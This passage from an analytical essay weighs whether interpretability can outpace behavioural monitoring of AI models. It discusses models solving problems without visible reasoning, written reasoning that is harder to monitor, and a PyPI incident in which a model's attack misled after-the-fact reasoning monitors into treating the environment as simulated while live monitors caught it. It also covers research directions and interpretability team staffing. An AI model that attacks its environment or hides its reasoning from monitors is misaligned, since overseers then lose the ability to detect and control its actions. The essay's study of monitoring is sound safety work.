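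The best reply is that behavioural methods may be getting worse just as people come to depend on them. Companies train models heavily to sound helpful and friendly, so a model's outputs could become a poorer guide to its reasoning than its internals. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of an earlier model.

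The PyPI incident partly supports this reply. When Anthropic tested newer monitors on the transcript, those that read the model's reasoning after the fact missed the attack because the reasoning misled them into treating the environment as simulated. NLAs detected signs that it was real. But Anthropic's live monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour without requiring information about what the model was thinking.

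The reply is a good reason to invest in interpretability, but it doesn't show that interpretability will be reliable. The results so far fit Nanda's view better than the more ambitious one. He could be right even if Anthropic met its goal, because he wants near certainty about systems far smarter than people, while the goal is only to reliably detect *most* problems. His own team had acted on his view by December 2025, when *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith, Nanda and six others, announced a turn from ambitious reverse engineering to directly useful problems. Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later.

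### What results reveal about staffing

Falling short of the goal doesn't show that Anthropic hired too few interpretability researchers. The problem may be harder than Amodei thought, in which case a team three times the size might have produced much the same results. Success wouldn't have shown that the team was large either, since one good idea can matter more than dozens of hires.

Kit Fraser-Taliente invented the original NLA method while he was in the Anthropic Fellows programme, and a count of permanent staff might leave out fellows. Two other researchers had independently proposed something similar in 2023, and an outsider developed a closely related method at about the same time. Shone and Dunlap also did their work on neurons through the programme, and another fellow led the project that improved the Jacobian lens. Much of the notable work of 2026 is therefore weak evidence of how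 many permanent researchers Anthropic had.

Results are better evidence of how the existing staff spend their time. Lindsey writes that the team has recently put significant effort into investigating incidents, and each new model also needs an assessment. These jobs recur and have deadlines, so they leave less time for long-term research unless the team grows. If a team of 50 moved 20 people from basic science to investigations, it would still have 50 people on interpretability.
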